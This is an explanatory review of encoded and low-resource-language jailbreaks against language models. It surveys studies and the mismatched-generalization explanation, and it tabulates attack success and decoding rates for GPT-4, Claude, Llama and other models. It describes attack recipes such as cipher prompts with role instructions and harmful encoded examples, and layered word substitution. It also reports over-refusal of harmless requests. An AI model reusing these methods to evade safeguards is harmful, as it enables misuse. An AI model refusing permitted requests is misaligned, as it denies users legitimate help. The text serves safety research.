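# Encoded and low-resource-language jailbreaks, and whether more capable AI models are more exposed to them

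## How models learn to read codes and learn to refuse

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies that offer these models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. A jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer to such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks use role play or misleading instructions. Others change only the request's written form, by putting it into Base64 (a standard way of representing computer data as text), a cipher, an invented code, or a language that appears rarely on the web.

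From 2023 onward, researchers found that models sometimes answered requests written in codes or low-resource languages that they refused in plain English. The usual explanation is that a model learns to read many more kinds of text than its safety training covers. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*. If this explanation is right, a weaker model that cannot read a code should be unaffected by it, and a more capable model might be vulnerable to more codes.

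### From web text to refusals

Developers train a model in stages, and the largest by far is pretraining. They gather enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the model until it predicts that text well, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers clean and weight the text, but it contains nearly every kind of text people put online, including forum arguments, program code, recipes in dozens of languages and hobbyists' pages about cryptography. By learning to predict all of this, the model picks up many abilities that nobody set out to teach it.

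At this point the model only continues text. If someone types a question, it may well continue with another question. Instruction training teaches it to answer. Developers train it on example requests with good replies, then usually on pairs of replies with the better one labeled, and in many cases they then reward replies that pass some check. Safety training belongs to this later phase. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and it learns to refuse similar requests. Whether an encoded jailbreak works depends on how similar a request must be for the model to refuse it.

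The companies behind the best-known commercial models publish little about their training data, so open models give the best view of how much data each stage of training uses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of more selective material, then another 50 or 100 billion that included many long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that all later training used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. The corresponding figures it gives for SmolLM3, another open model, are 8 trillion and 37.5 billion.

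About 5% of the prompts in the instruction data for the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3 (110,295 of 2,152,112) come from three safety collections. The number of refusals is smaller, because one of these collections, which *WildGuard* (2024) introduced, deliberately includes harmless requests and ordinary answers as well as harmful requests and refusals.

The safety examples also cover a narrow range of languages and formats. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes existing safety datasets as heavily centred on English, in both language and culture. Wei and colleagues thought the safety training of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2023, probably contained nothing as unnatural as an instruction in Base64. They could not check because neither company had released the data.

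### Refused, answered or unclear

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to help, with or without an explanation. To test a jailbreak, researchers take requests that the model normally refuses, rewrite each one, and label the replies. Wei and colleagues labeled replies by hand as refused, answered or unclear. A reply counted as refused if the model declined, and as answered if it gave an on-topic response to the original request. All other replies were unclear, including those in which the model did not understand the message or went off topic, such as by giving instructions for a bath bomb when asked about an explosive bomb. The labels do not measure accuracy, so a vague or mistaken answer still counts as answered.

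The "unclear" label matters more for codes than for other jailbreaks. A study that counts only harmful and harmless replies can't distinguish a model that reads an encoded request and declines, as its developers wanted, from one that produces gibberish because it couldn't read the request. Both replies are harmless, but the next version of the second model may be able to read the request.

Studies in other languages have the same problem but define their categories slightly differently. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sorted replies into three categories: safe, harmful, and unrelated or invalid. Their safe category is broader than the refused label in *Jailbroken* because it includes both outright refusals and any other reply without unsafe content or misinformation.

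### One question in three codes

The table shows a harmless question in plain English and in three encoded forms.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | `How do I boil an egg?` |
| Base64 | `SG93IGRvIEkgYm9pbCBhbiBlZ2c/` |
| Shift cipher (13 places) | `Ubj qb V obvy na rtt?` |
| Invented letter mapping | `Qmc xm F tmfu zk rpp?` |

Base64 is a public standard that uses no secret key. A computer stores each character of plain English text as eight binary digits. Base64 takes three characters at a time, splits their 24 digits into four groups of six, and looks up each group in a fixed table of 64 symbols. For example, a computer stores "How" as 72, 111 and 119. Regrouped in sixes, the same binary digits make 18, 6, 61 and 55, which correspond to S, G, 9 and 3 in the table.

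A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and starts again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, known as ROT13, H becomes U, and a second shift of 13 brings back the original. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. There are only 25 possible shifts, so a person can break the cipher by trying them all.

For the last row, the writer makes a private table that replaces letters with no pattern, so H becomes Q, O becomes M, W becomes C and so on. There are about 400 million billion billion possible tables. To decode the text, a reader needs the table, enough examples to reconstruct it, or a lot of coded text and some codebreaking skill.

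A model is much more likely to have seen some of these forms in training than others. Base64 is common on the web, in program code, in the raw text of emails and in tutorials that print the encoded and plain versions side by side. Wei and colleagues think large models probably picked it up in pretraining and learned to follow instructions written in it. Current models read it almost perfectly. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) reports a test in which Claude, GPT and Gemini models each recovered 86 or 87 of 87 Base64 messages.

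Shift ciphers show the effect of exposure more clearly, because the rule stays the same while some shifts are much more common than others. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted the shifts in a large public collection of web text. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common, with 13 more than 100 times as frequent as 12. They then had GPT-4 decode ordinary sentences, telling it the shift each time and giving it a worked example. It got 82% right for a shift of 1 and 76% for a shift of 3, but only 2% for a shift of 2, which is no harder to decode. Its wrong answers were often fluent sentences. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in a shift of 12, it returned a sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse. Accuracy did not match web frequency exactly, since GPT-4 did worse on 13 than on 1 or 3 even though 13 is by far the most common.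 McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from the collection they counted.

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reached a similar result with later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and concluded that models decode only the methods that occur in pretraining text. That conclusion is probably too strong for the newest systems, because many of them write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lets them apply a stated rule letter by letter. As a group, they are still far from reliable. In August 2026, *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models single words to decode, with the rule in the prompt. Average accuracy was somewhere around 50 to 60%, though that figure combines strong models with cheap ones.

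A model can't have learned a newly invented code in pretraining, so it has to work from what is in the prompt, which might be the key, a word list, or pairs of coded and plain sentences. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing permanently, so the new skill is gone when the conversation ends. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) studies codes that swap whole tokens, so that "school" might always appear as "apple". Because the swap is consistent and reversible, a model can in principle learn it from enough examples.

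In practice this can be hard. In *Rashid*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) scrambled the letters of texts in ten languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to translate them into English. When the prompt contained only the scrambled text, the output had almost nothing to do with the original. It improved when the prompt also supplied word meanings, three translated examples and notes on grammar. Even then, only 11.9% of the outputs scored better than the worst possible mark on a measure that counts translation errors. The model's translations from English into the scrambled languages were barely better than word-for-word substitution. This was harder than reading an English question with the key beside it, because Bafna and colleagues withheld the letter table and started from languages other than English.

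### Languages with little text on the web

A low-resource language is a human language with little text in models' training data. Marx and Dunaiski use a common cut-off of under 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages often used as a source of pretraining data. They report that Afrikaans and Kiswahili each make up 0.0095% of the archive and isiXhosa 0.0007%. The label refers to the amount of text online, regardless of how many people speak the language.

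A low-resource language such as isiXhosa resembles a cipher in one respect, because a model may understand a request in it even though its safety training included few or no examples in that language. But people speak isiXhosa, and someone who writes to a model in it is usually not hiding anything. No fixed rule converts it into English, either. Decoding Base64 restores the original characters exactly, whereas translation takes vocabulary, grammar and judgement, and two good translators will produce different sentences.

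Marx and Dunaiski estimated the loss by putting English prompts through Google Translate into each language and back, then scoring the overlap with the original wording on a scale where 1 means identical. Afrikaans averaged 0.67, Kiswahili 0.52 and isiXhosa 0.48, though some of the lost overlap is harmless rephrasing. Afrikaans and Kiswahili have the same share of the archive, so that share is only a rough guide to how well software handles a language. Afrikaans probably benefits from its closeness to Dutch.

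### Three rates, and the cost of refusing everything

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as judged by a stated rule. The rule needs to be stated because studies judge replies differently. In *Jailbroken*, the researchers read every reply themselves, while Neuwinger and colleagues used another language model to judge them.

Decoding rate is the share of encoded messages that a model correctly turns back into plain text. It helps show whether a low attack success rate might be due to the model not understanding the messages, but it depends heavily on what counts as correct. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested models on encoding and decoding together, using Morse code and shift ciphers. GPT-5 got only 40% of the items exactly right, yet its output had an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct text, where 1 is a perfect match. A person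 could read most messages with that few wrong letters. A jailbreak often needs only the gist, so an exact-match score can understate a model's ability to follow a code.

Researchers measure over-refusal as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. An attack success rate means little without this measure. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test across 60 languages, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered only 0.4% of translated harmful requests but also refused 31.8% of their harmless counterparts. The 31.8% figure may be too high, because safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in a sample they reviewed.

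A developer could cut the attack success rate for encoded requests to nearly zero by training a model to refuse all encoded text. This would hurt programmers most, because they often paste Base64 into models in configuration files, email headers and images embedded in web pages. People on message boards use ROT13 by convention, often to hide spoilers or riddle answers. Puzzle solvers, cryptography students and amateur radio operators also have innocent reasons to ask about codes.

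Refusing small languages would do far more harm, because it would deny isiZulu speakers, for example, help with homework or a letter to a landlord. Safety training already reduces helpfulness more for speakers of other languages than for English speakers, according to *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026). The study compared four open models with versions whose refusal mechanism had been disabled, using harmless questions that sound alarming. A judge model picked the more helpful reply. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, it generally preferred the disabled version more often than it did in English. On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the difference; the safety-trained models answered, but with less usable detail.

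## The mismatch explanation and what it predicts

By spring 2023, the companies behind the leading chatbots had given them extensive safety training and updated them against jailbreaks that users posted online, but jailbreaks still worked. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, only one of which involves codes.

Most role-play jailbreaks work because of competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, it might include a harmless-looking instruction about the wording of the reply that the model can't follow if it refuses. Training has rewarded the model for following such instructions, and once it has started to comply, a sudden refusal is an unlikely continuation. When the researchers replaced the added instruction with a neutral one, the effect mostly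 disappeared.

Mismatched generalization occurs without such a conflict, when safety training doesn't cover something the model can do. A request in Base64, for example, doesn't resemble anything the model learned to refuse, so the model answers it like any other. The same could happen with any other ability the training leaves out, such as writing in an unusual output format. A single prompt can exploit both causes, as the most successful ones in the study did. So a test that combines an encoding with other tricks is weak evidence about mismatch alone.

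Wei and colleagues had only indirect evidence for this. Later work gives some reason to expect safe behaviour to generalize less well than ability, though it did not test codes. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone and a language model that handles customer records to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks. The researchers also proved that, for a simple control problem, a small change in the task can require a larger change in behaviour when safety matters than when it doesn't.

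### Why scale alone would not fix it

For competing objectives, the argument starts from what training optimizes. Wei and colleagues take the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Roughly, its training maximized this sum:

*reward for replies that people prefer − penalty for drifting from the earlier model + reward for still predicting ordinary text well*

Only one of the three terms in the training objective promotes safety, by rewarding replies that people prefer. The other two keep the model close to its earlier behavior, so even safety training involves a trade-off between safety and that behavior. A larger model trained on the same objective faces the same trade-off. "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" suggests that a full fix might mean building in human values from pretraining onward.

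This shows that the conflict persists as models grow, but not that refusals lose as often. A larger model might strike the balance better.

For mismatched generalization, they argued that more data and larger models don't guarantee that safety training will cover everything a model can do, and that scale could even make the problem worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow instructions in Base64, while GPT-4 could, with fewer safeguards than in plain English. They expected this pattern to continue and suggested that GPT-5 might follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably.

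They also warned of a "combinatorially growing attack surface", since people can combine simple rewritings. If a model can follow ten rewritings and every combination of them, a request can take 1,023 forms, ignoring order. With twenty rewritings it can take 1,048,575, and no developer could write safety examples for each. But a model that refused based on what a request means, whatever its form, would need only one skill to cover them all, so the warning matters most if safety training has to cover each form separately.

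Wei and colleagues proposed safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be at least as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it, and people who label training data may have similar trouble. Wei and colleagues thought future models would probably need such parity, but they didn't say it would be enough. GPT-4 could read Base64 and still answered some harmful requests written in it, so a safeguard must also act on the harmful requests it can read.

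### A formula for success

To get a harmful answer through a code, three things have to happen: the model decodes the request, it doesn't refuse, and its answer is of some use. That gives a rough formula:

**success = chance of decoding × chance of not refusing once decoded × chance that the answer is useful**

The last probability, that the answer is useful, applies only to requests that the model has decoded and not refused. According to the mismatch explanation, a more capable model is more likely to decode a request but still unlikely to refuse it, because safety training never covered the encoding. The numbers below are invented, with the probability of a useful answer fixed at 0.5.

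| Invented model | Decodes | Does not refuse | Useful | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Later | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The attack's success rate rises from 2% on the weak model to 27% on the next, then falls to 5% on the later one. The weak model is hard to attack only because it can rarely decode the requests. It would refuse just one in five of those it did decode. The later model decodes every request and refuses nine in ten, but the attack still succeeds two and a half times as often as on the weak model. Many studies don't score whether the answers are useful, and they would report 4%, 54% and 10% for the same three models.

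With usefulness fixed, a gain in capability raises success only if decoding grows by a larger factor than non-refusal shrinks. If D is the chance of decoding and N the chance of not refusing, the condition for moving from model 1 to model 2 is:

D₂ / D₁ > N₁ / N₂

From the weak model to the middle one, the decoding rate rises 18-fold and the non-refusal rate falls by a factor of 1.33, so the success rate rises. From the middle model to the later one, the decoding rate rises by a factor of only 1.11, while the non-refusal rate falls by a factor of 6. Once a model decodes 90% of requests, better decoding can raise its success rate by at most a ninth, so further changes depend almost entirely on refusal and usefulness. The formula doesn't explain why the later model refuses more. It may be better at recognizing harm, or its developer may have added encoded requests to safety training.

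The formula also assumes that a model either decodes a request or doesn't, and that a request it can't decode never gets a useful harmful answer. But a model may need only a partial understanding to give one. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four small models recovered at most 48.4% of the goals behind requests in lower-resource languages, yet an average of 52.7% of their replies were harmful. Either a partial understanding was often enough, or the recovery test was harder than answering the requests.

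A larger difficulty is that a model may be able to decode a request when asked to, yet not do so when answering it. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested this on ten open models with 200 harmful requests in each of three rewritings: Arabic in the Latin letters and digits people use in chat (Arabizi), Hindi in a standard Latin transliteration, and English with some letters replaced by digits. In one test, the model had to pick the meaning of a rewritten request from four similar options, without replying to the request. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, chose correctly for 78.5% of the Arabizi requests. When it was given those requests to reply to, it answered or refused only about 6% of them, and most of its other replies were off topic.

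Putting 78.5% into the formula would therefore predict far more harmful answers than the model gave. Across 12,000 replies from the ten models, including replies to the original versions, only 1.0% contained specific, usable harmful content. The decoding figure has to reflect how often the model decodes requests when it is answering normally. One way to estimate this is to send harmless requests in the same code and count how many get a sensible reply.

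### What a wider attack surface could mean

People who say that capable models have a wider attack surface may mean that these models understand more codes. That is close to what Wei and colleagues meant, and capable models have learned the best-known codes. But understanding a code makes a model more vulnerable only if it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests in that code, so a model could learn many new codes without gaining any weaknesses.

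They may instead mean that a given code succeeds more often, which is what the formula describes. A new model might understand more codes than its predecessor while each of the old codes works less often.

A third possibility is that each success does more harm. This is separate from the usefulness factor, which covers only the quality of the answer. A weak model's correct answer might repeat what a search engine would find, while a strong model might solve a problem that the user could not. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) warned that the potential harm from misuse "increases dramatically" as models gain intelligence and autonomy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable Claude models lost less of their accuracy when jailbroken. In the invented example, the later model's success rate is less than a fifth of the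 middle one's, but if each success did ten times the harm, the expected harm would nearly double.

### The opposing prediction

A model that can decode a request may also be able to recognize it as harmful. If so, the same gain in capability that makes a model better at decoding harmful requests would also make it more likely to refuse them.

The idea that larger models might be safer predates *Jailbroken*. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes attacks on models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Among models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, larger ones were harder to attack. The other types, including a plain language model, showed no trend with size. Size seems to have helped only when combined with safety training.

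A larger study, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. It had language models try to talk other models into harmful answers, in more than 600 pairings. More capable targets were generally harder to break, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted much better than their capability would suggest, probably because of heavy safety tuning. However, these results carry over poorly to encoded jailbreaks, because persuasion works by outwitting the target, whereas anyone can produce Base64 with a free converter, however capable the target is.

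The closest early example involving codes comes from OpenAI, which trained o1 on the text of its safety policies and taught it to reason about them before answering. In the published example, o1 received a request in ROT13 for help evading the police. It decoded the message letter by letter in its written reasoning, noted that the user was trying to trick it, checked the policy and refused. So an OpenAI model could read the cipher before GPT-5 came out, as Wei and colleagues had half expected, but in this single example, which OpenAI chose, reading it led to a refusal.

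Writing out the decoded text probably matters a great deal, because it turns an unfamiliar input into the kind that safety training covered. Bin Safi tested this by having five models convert a rewritten request into its original script, then respond to their own conversion. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewriting. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, went from refusing 34% of requests in transliterated Hindi to refusing 86%. This fits both views, because refusal depends on the form of the request, as the mismatch explanation holds, and a model that decodes well can restore the original form. It is still unclear whether capable models will do this conversion unprompted.

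A model can also recognize that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) examined the internal activity of three open models. A pattern that separated harmful from harmless requests in widely used languages still separated them well in most low-resource languages. Yet average refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in the widely used languages to 43.9% in the low-resource ones. The signal was weaker in the low-resource languages, and artificially strengthening it restored many of the refusals. Greater capability would therefore have to improve how reliably models refuse requests they recognize as harmful, as well as how well they understand the language.

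### What would count against each view

The cleanest test would compare two models that differ in capability but had the same safety training, using a code that this training never included. The results would count against the mismatch explanation if the stronger model read the code well, refused harmful requests in it about as often as in plain English, and still answered harmless ones. They would also count against it if weak models that couldn't read the code gave harmful answers anyway. They would count against the opposing prediction if the stronger model gave more harmful answers in the code than the weaker one, especially if its written reasoning showed that it had decoded the request correctly.

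The harmless requests are essential for checking whether a model still distinguishes them from harmful ones. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones in plain text. When the researchers replaced letters with look-alike characters and told the model about the encoding, it refused 99% of both. It was no longer telling the two apart, although the result on harmful requests alone would look like a success for the opposing view. The difference between the two refusal rates, which Zhang and colleagues call the harm gap, fell from 82 percentage points to zero for this model. For Qwen2.5-7B, which refused 91% of the harmful encoded requests, the gap was still 61 points.

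Developers usually change a model's capability and its safety training at the same time, so comparisons between commercial models rarely meet these conditions. Even if attack success clearly rose and then fell, extra safety examples could have caused the fall. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well, and that attacks in these languages had low success rates. A model can evidently understand a language without being highly vulnerable to attacks in it, but outsiders who don't know which languages Google's safety training covered can't tell whether capability or extra training was responsible.

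## Weaker and stronger models tested on the same codes

Wei and colleagues tested the mismatch explanation in April and May 2023 on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and a weaker OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests, taking half from OpenAI's published evaluation of GPT-4 and adapting the other half from Anthropic's testing. These requests were hard tests for a jailbreak because similar examples had informed the companies' safety training. The researchers also put one harmless question (the answer was "unicorn") through every jailbreak to check whether a model could still answer anything in that form.

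In the main Base64 test, the prompt contained the encoded request and asked for a reply in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one request (3%), gave unclear replies to 91%, and also failed the unicorn question. GPT-4 answered 11 requests (34%) and refused the other 21. Claude v1.3 answered 12 (38%) despite also failing the unicorn question, so a single harmless question is a crude check of whether a model can read Base64.

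The table shows the share of requests that each model answered, with the share of unclear replies in brackets. The models refused the rest.

| Form of the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3% (0%) | 3% (3%) | 0% (0%) |
| Base64 request, Base64 reply | 3% (91%) | 34% (0%) | 38% (6%) |
| Base64 request, plain reply | 0% (47%) | 9% (3%) | 0% (3%) |
| Plain request, Base64 reply | 0% (91%) | 6% (0%) | 3% (3%) |
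| Base64 request with no other text | 0% (100%) | 16% (3%) | 3% (3%) |
| ROT13 request | 6% (75%) | 16% (62%) | 3% (91%) |
| Popular role-play jailbreak | 97% (0%) | 75% (6%) | 0% (0%) |

With only 32 requests, GPT-4's 34% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 52%. That is well above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 3%, but GPT-4 and Claude differ by a single request.

### The effect of asking for an encoded reply

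When only the request was in Base64 and the model could reply in ordinary English, GPT-4 and Claude still refused most requests. GPT-4 refused 88% and answered three, compared with one in plain English. Claude refused 97% and answered none.

Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the input mattered more than encoding the output, and that encoding both was by far the most effective. Their data support the second conclusion much better than the first. GPT-4 answered three requests when only the input was encoded and two when only the output was. Claude answered none when only the input was encoded and one when only the output was.

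They took the effect of the encoded reply as a sign that the first words a model writes influence whether it refuses. This seems plausible, because refusals in training probably open with a few familiar phrases, and a model writing in Base64 can't use those phrases in their usual form. If so, some of the 34% comes from a gap in what the model learned to write, as well as in what it learned to read.

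GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 53% of the Base64 requests when it could reply in plain English. It couldn't answer the unicorn question in that form either, so it probably wasn't recognizing harm in most of the requests it refused.

### ROT13 and role play

ROT13 was too hard for all three models in 2023. GPT-4 did best, but 62% of its replies were still unclear. Of the 12 requests it clearly answered or refused, it answered five. Some replies were unclear because the model decoded the request slightly wrong. For example, when a ROT13 request asked where to buy unlicensed guns, the reply recommended websites for fonts.

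Role-play jailbreaks, by contrast, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. The most successful one, which people had shared online, got answers to 97% of the requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% from GPT-4. Another got answers to 66% of them from GPT-3.5 Turbo and none from GPT-4. Neither worked on Claude, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. That training seems to have been too broad, since Claude refused even the harmless unicorn question in both role plays.

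GPT-4 was therefore more exposed than GPT-3.5 Turbo to Base64 but less exposed to role play. The weaker model wasn't safer overall, because for each of the 32 requests, at least one jailbreak worked on each of the three models.

### Ciphers that only GPT-4 could use

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, compared later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, from June 2023, on other codes, including Morse code, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3, and ASCII, which gives each character a number. They took 199 questions in each of 11 domains, such as crime, insults and privacy, from a Chinese safety benchmark and translated them into English.

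Besides the encoded question, each prompt gave the model a role as an expert in the code, told it to communicate only in that code, explained the code, and included three encoded examples of an assistant giving harmful replies. Human annotators checked 50 replies per code on the crime questions and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant to the question. GPT-4 itself judged whether replies were unsafe.

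In the Caesar cipher, none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were valid, compared with 94% of GPT-4's. The share of valid replies in Morse code was 0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 86% for GPT-4, and in ASCII it was 48% and 100%. Yuan and colleagues also tested both models on 100 harmless instructions. GPT-4 carried out 84% of them correctly in the Caesar cipher and 98% in ASCII, while GPT-3.5 Turbo carried out 0% and 37%.

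On the crime questions, 73.4% of GPT-4's replies were unsafe in the Caesar cipher, 68.3% in ASCII and 55.3% in Morse. The paper reports an unsafe rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo only in ASCII (37.2%), because the model produced almost no valid replies in the other two codes. Neither model gave an unsafe reply to the same questions in plain English without the special prompt.

Both models could use ASCII to some extent, so the ASCII results make it possible to roughly separate how often each model understood a question from how often it refused to answer. If all the unsafe replies were valid ones, about 78% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's valid replies were unsafe, compared with 68% of GPT-4's. By this estimate, GPT-4 was no more likely than the weaker model to give a harmful answer once it understood the question, but it understood about twice as often. The mismatch explanation predicts this, but the estimate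 is shaky because the validity figures rest on 50 replies and the automatic judge matched human annotators on only 79% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASCII replies, compared with 98% of GPT-4's.

### How much of the effect came from the cipher

One condition used plain English instead of a cipher for the question, the examples and the reply. The prompt kept only the harmful examples and a role instruction that mentioned an unspecified code. GPT-4's replies were unsafe 70.9% of the time, almost the same as with the Caesar cipher, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's were unsafe 38.2% of the time.

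Yuan and colleagues suggested that this condition brings out a "secret cipher" inside the models. A simpler reading is that it works like role play, because the instruction and the examples both favor a harmful reply. The wording of the instruction clearly mattered, since GPT-4's unsafe rate fell to 1.0% when the researchers made it refer to English instead of a code. GPT-4 was nearly twice as vulnerable as GPT-3.5 Turbo in this condition even though there was nothing to decode, so better decoding can't explain all of the difference between the two models.

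In the paper's ablations, the researchers removed or replaced one part of the prompt at a time, which helps separate the causes. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies from GPT-4 to the crime questions in English. A dash means the model gave hardly any valid replies.

| Prompt | Morse | Caesar | ASCII | No cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 55.3 | 73.4 | 68.3 | 70.9 |
| Without the role instruction | 60.8 | 52.8 | 57.8 | 1.0 |
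| Without any examples | – | – | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| With harmless examples | 39.7 | 25.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Without a cipher, removing either the role instruction or the harmful examples from the prompt cut the unsafe rate to 3% or less. When the prompt used a cipher, more than half of GPT-4's replies were unsafe even without the role instruction.

The last row probably gives the best estimate of the cipher's own effect. That test kept the role instruction but used harmless examples, so the model learned to use the code without seeing an assistant behave badly. Compared with the 1.0% in plain English, the Caesar cipher added about 25 percentage points, Morse about 39, and ASCII only one. On this estimate, Caesar and Morse had a real effect on GPT-4, though a considerably smaller one than the headline 73.4% suggests, while the ASCII result depended almost entirely on the harmful examples.

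With harmless examples, ASCII was also more effective on the weaker model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe replies 22.6% of the time, compared with GPT-4's 2.0%.

### The exception in Chinese

The Chinese tests used codes that replace each character with its number in a computing standard. With Unicode numbers, GPT-4 again gave more valid replies than GPT-3.5 Turbo, 98% against 72%. But on the crime questions, 10.7% of GPT-4's replies were unsafe, compared with 26.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Dividing the unsafe rate by the valid rate, as before, suggests that roughly 11% of GPT-4's valid replies were unsafe, against 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. In the formula for success, GPT-4's decoding rate was about 1.4 times as high, but its non-refusal rate was less than a third as high, so the attack succeeded less often against GPT-4.

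This doesn't hold outside the crime domain. Averaged over all 11 domains, the unsafe rate with Unicode rose from 17.4% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 45.2% on GPT-4. Perhaps OpenAI's safety training focused more on crime than on insults or unfair generalizations about groups. In those two domains, GPT-4 almost always gave unsafe replies under the most effective codes. Many questions outside the crime domain are also fairly mild, such as whether long phone use harms eyesight, and the unsafe replies to them were rude or unhelpful rather than dangerous.

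### The same ciphers on more models

Yuan and colleagues tried six other models on a smaller scale. None could hold a conversation in the Caesar cipher, and only Anthropic's Claude 2 could do so in ASCII. It gave valid replies 96% of the time and no unsafe ones, so an inability to read the code doesn't explain its safety here. GPT-4, which read ASCII about equally well, gave unsafe replies to 68.3% of the questions.

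*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a larger independent check, tested eight models on 440 requests in four codes. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, complied with 30% of the requests in plain English, 42% in ASCII and 46% in a Caesar cipher. The plain-English figure is high because the set includes requests that many developers allow, such as those for legal advice. The other seven models complied with at most 5% in any of the codes. Mistral 7B, a small open model, complied with 67% in plain English but between 0% and 2% in the codes.

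These figures support the mismatch explanation as it applies to weak models. Mistral 7B was easy to misuse in English, and it appeared safe with encoded requests only because it couldn't follow them. Xie and colleagues report that most of the models often produced nonsense, which their two-way scoring counted as refusal. Because of this scoring, we also can't tell why GPT-4o complied with only 10% of requests in Morse and none in Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet.

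### Decoding rates beside attack success

In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024, revised 2025), Handa, Zhang and colleagues measured decoding and attack success for the same models and codes. They used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and tested four models: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. They also wrote sentences that nudged the models toward answering, and tested these without any code as a baseline.

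One of their codes, word substitution, swaps some of the words in a request and gives the model a list of the swaps. "How do I boil an egg?" might become "How do I paint a river?", with a note that "paint" stands for "boil" and "river" for "egg". The particular swaps won't be in any training data, but undoing them takes almost no skill.

In each cell below, the decoding rate comes first and the attack success rate second.

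| Form | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English with a nudge | – / 0% | – / 8% | – / 48% | – / 66% |
| Base64 | 100% / 10% | 86% / 46% | 78% / 44% | 0% / 16% |
| ROT13 | 98% / 24% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 28% | 0% / 6% |
| Letters of each word reversed | 94% / 40% | 8% / 66% | 14% / 32% | 2% / 32% |
| Word substitution | 98% / 40% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 54% | 90% / 88% |
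| Word substitution with a second code on top | 92% / 78% | 2% / 24% | 8% / 46% | 0% / 46% |

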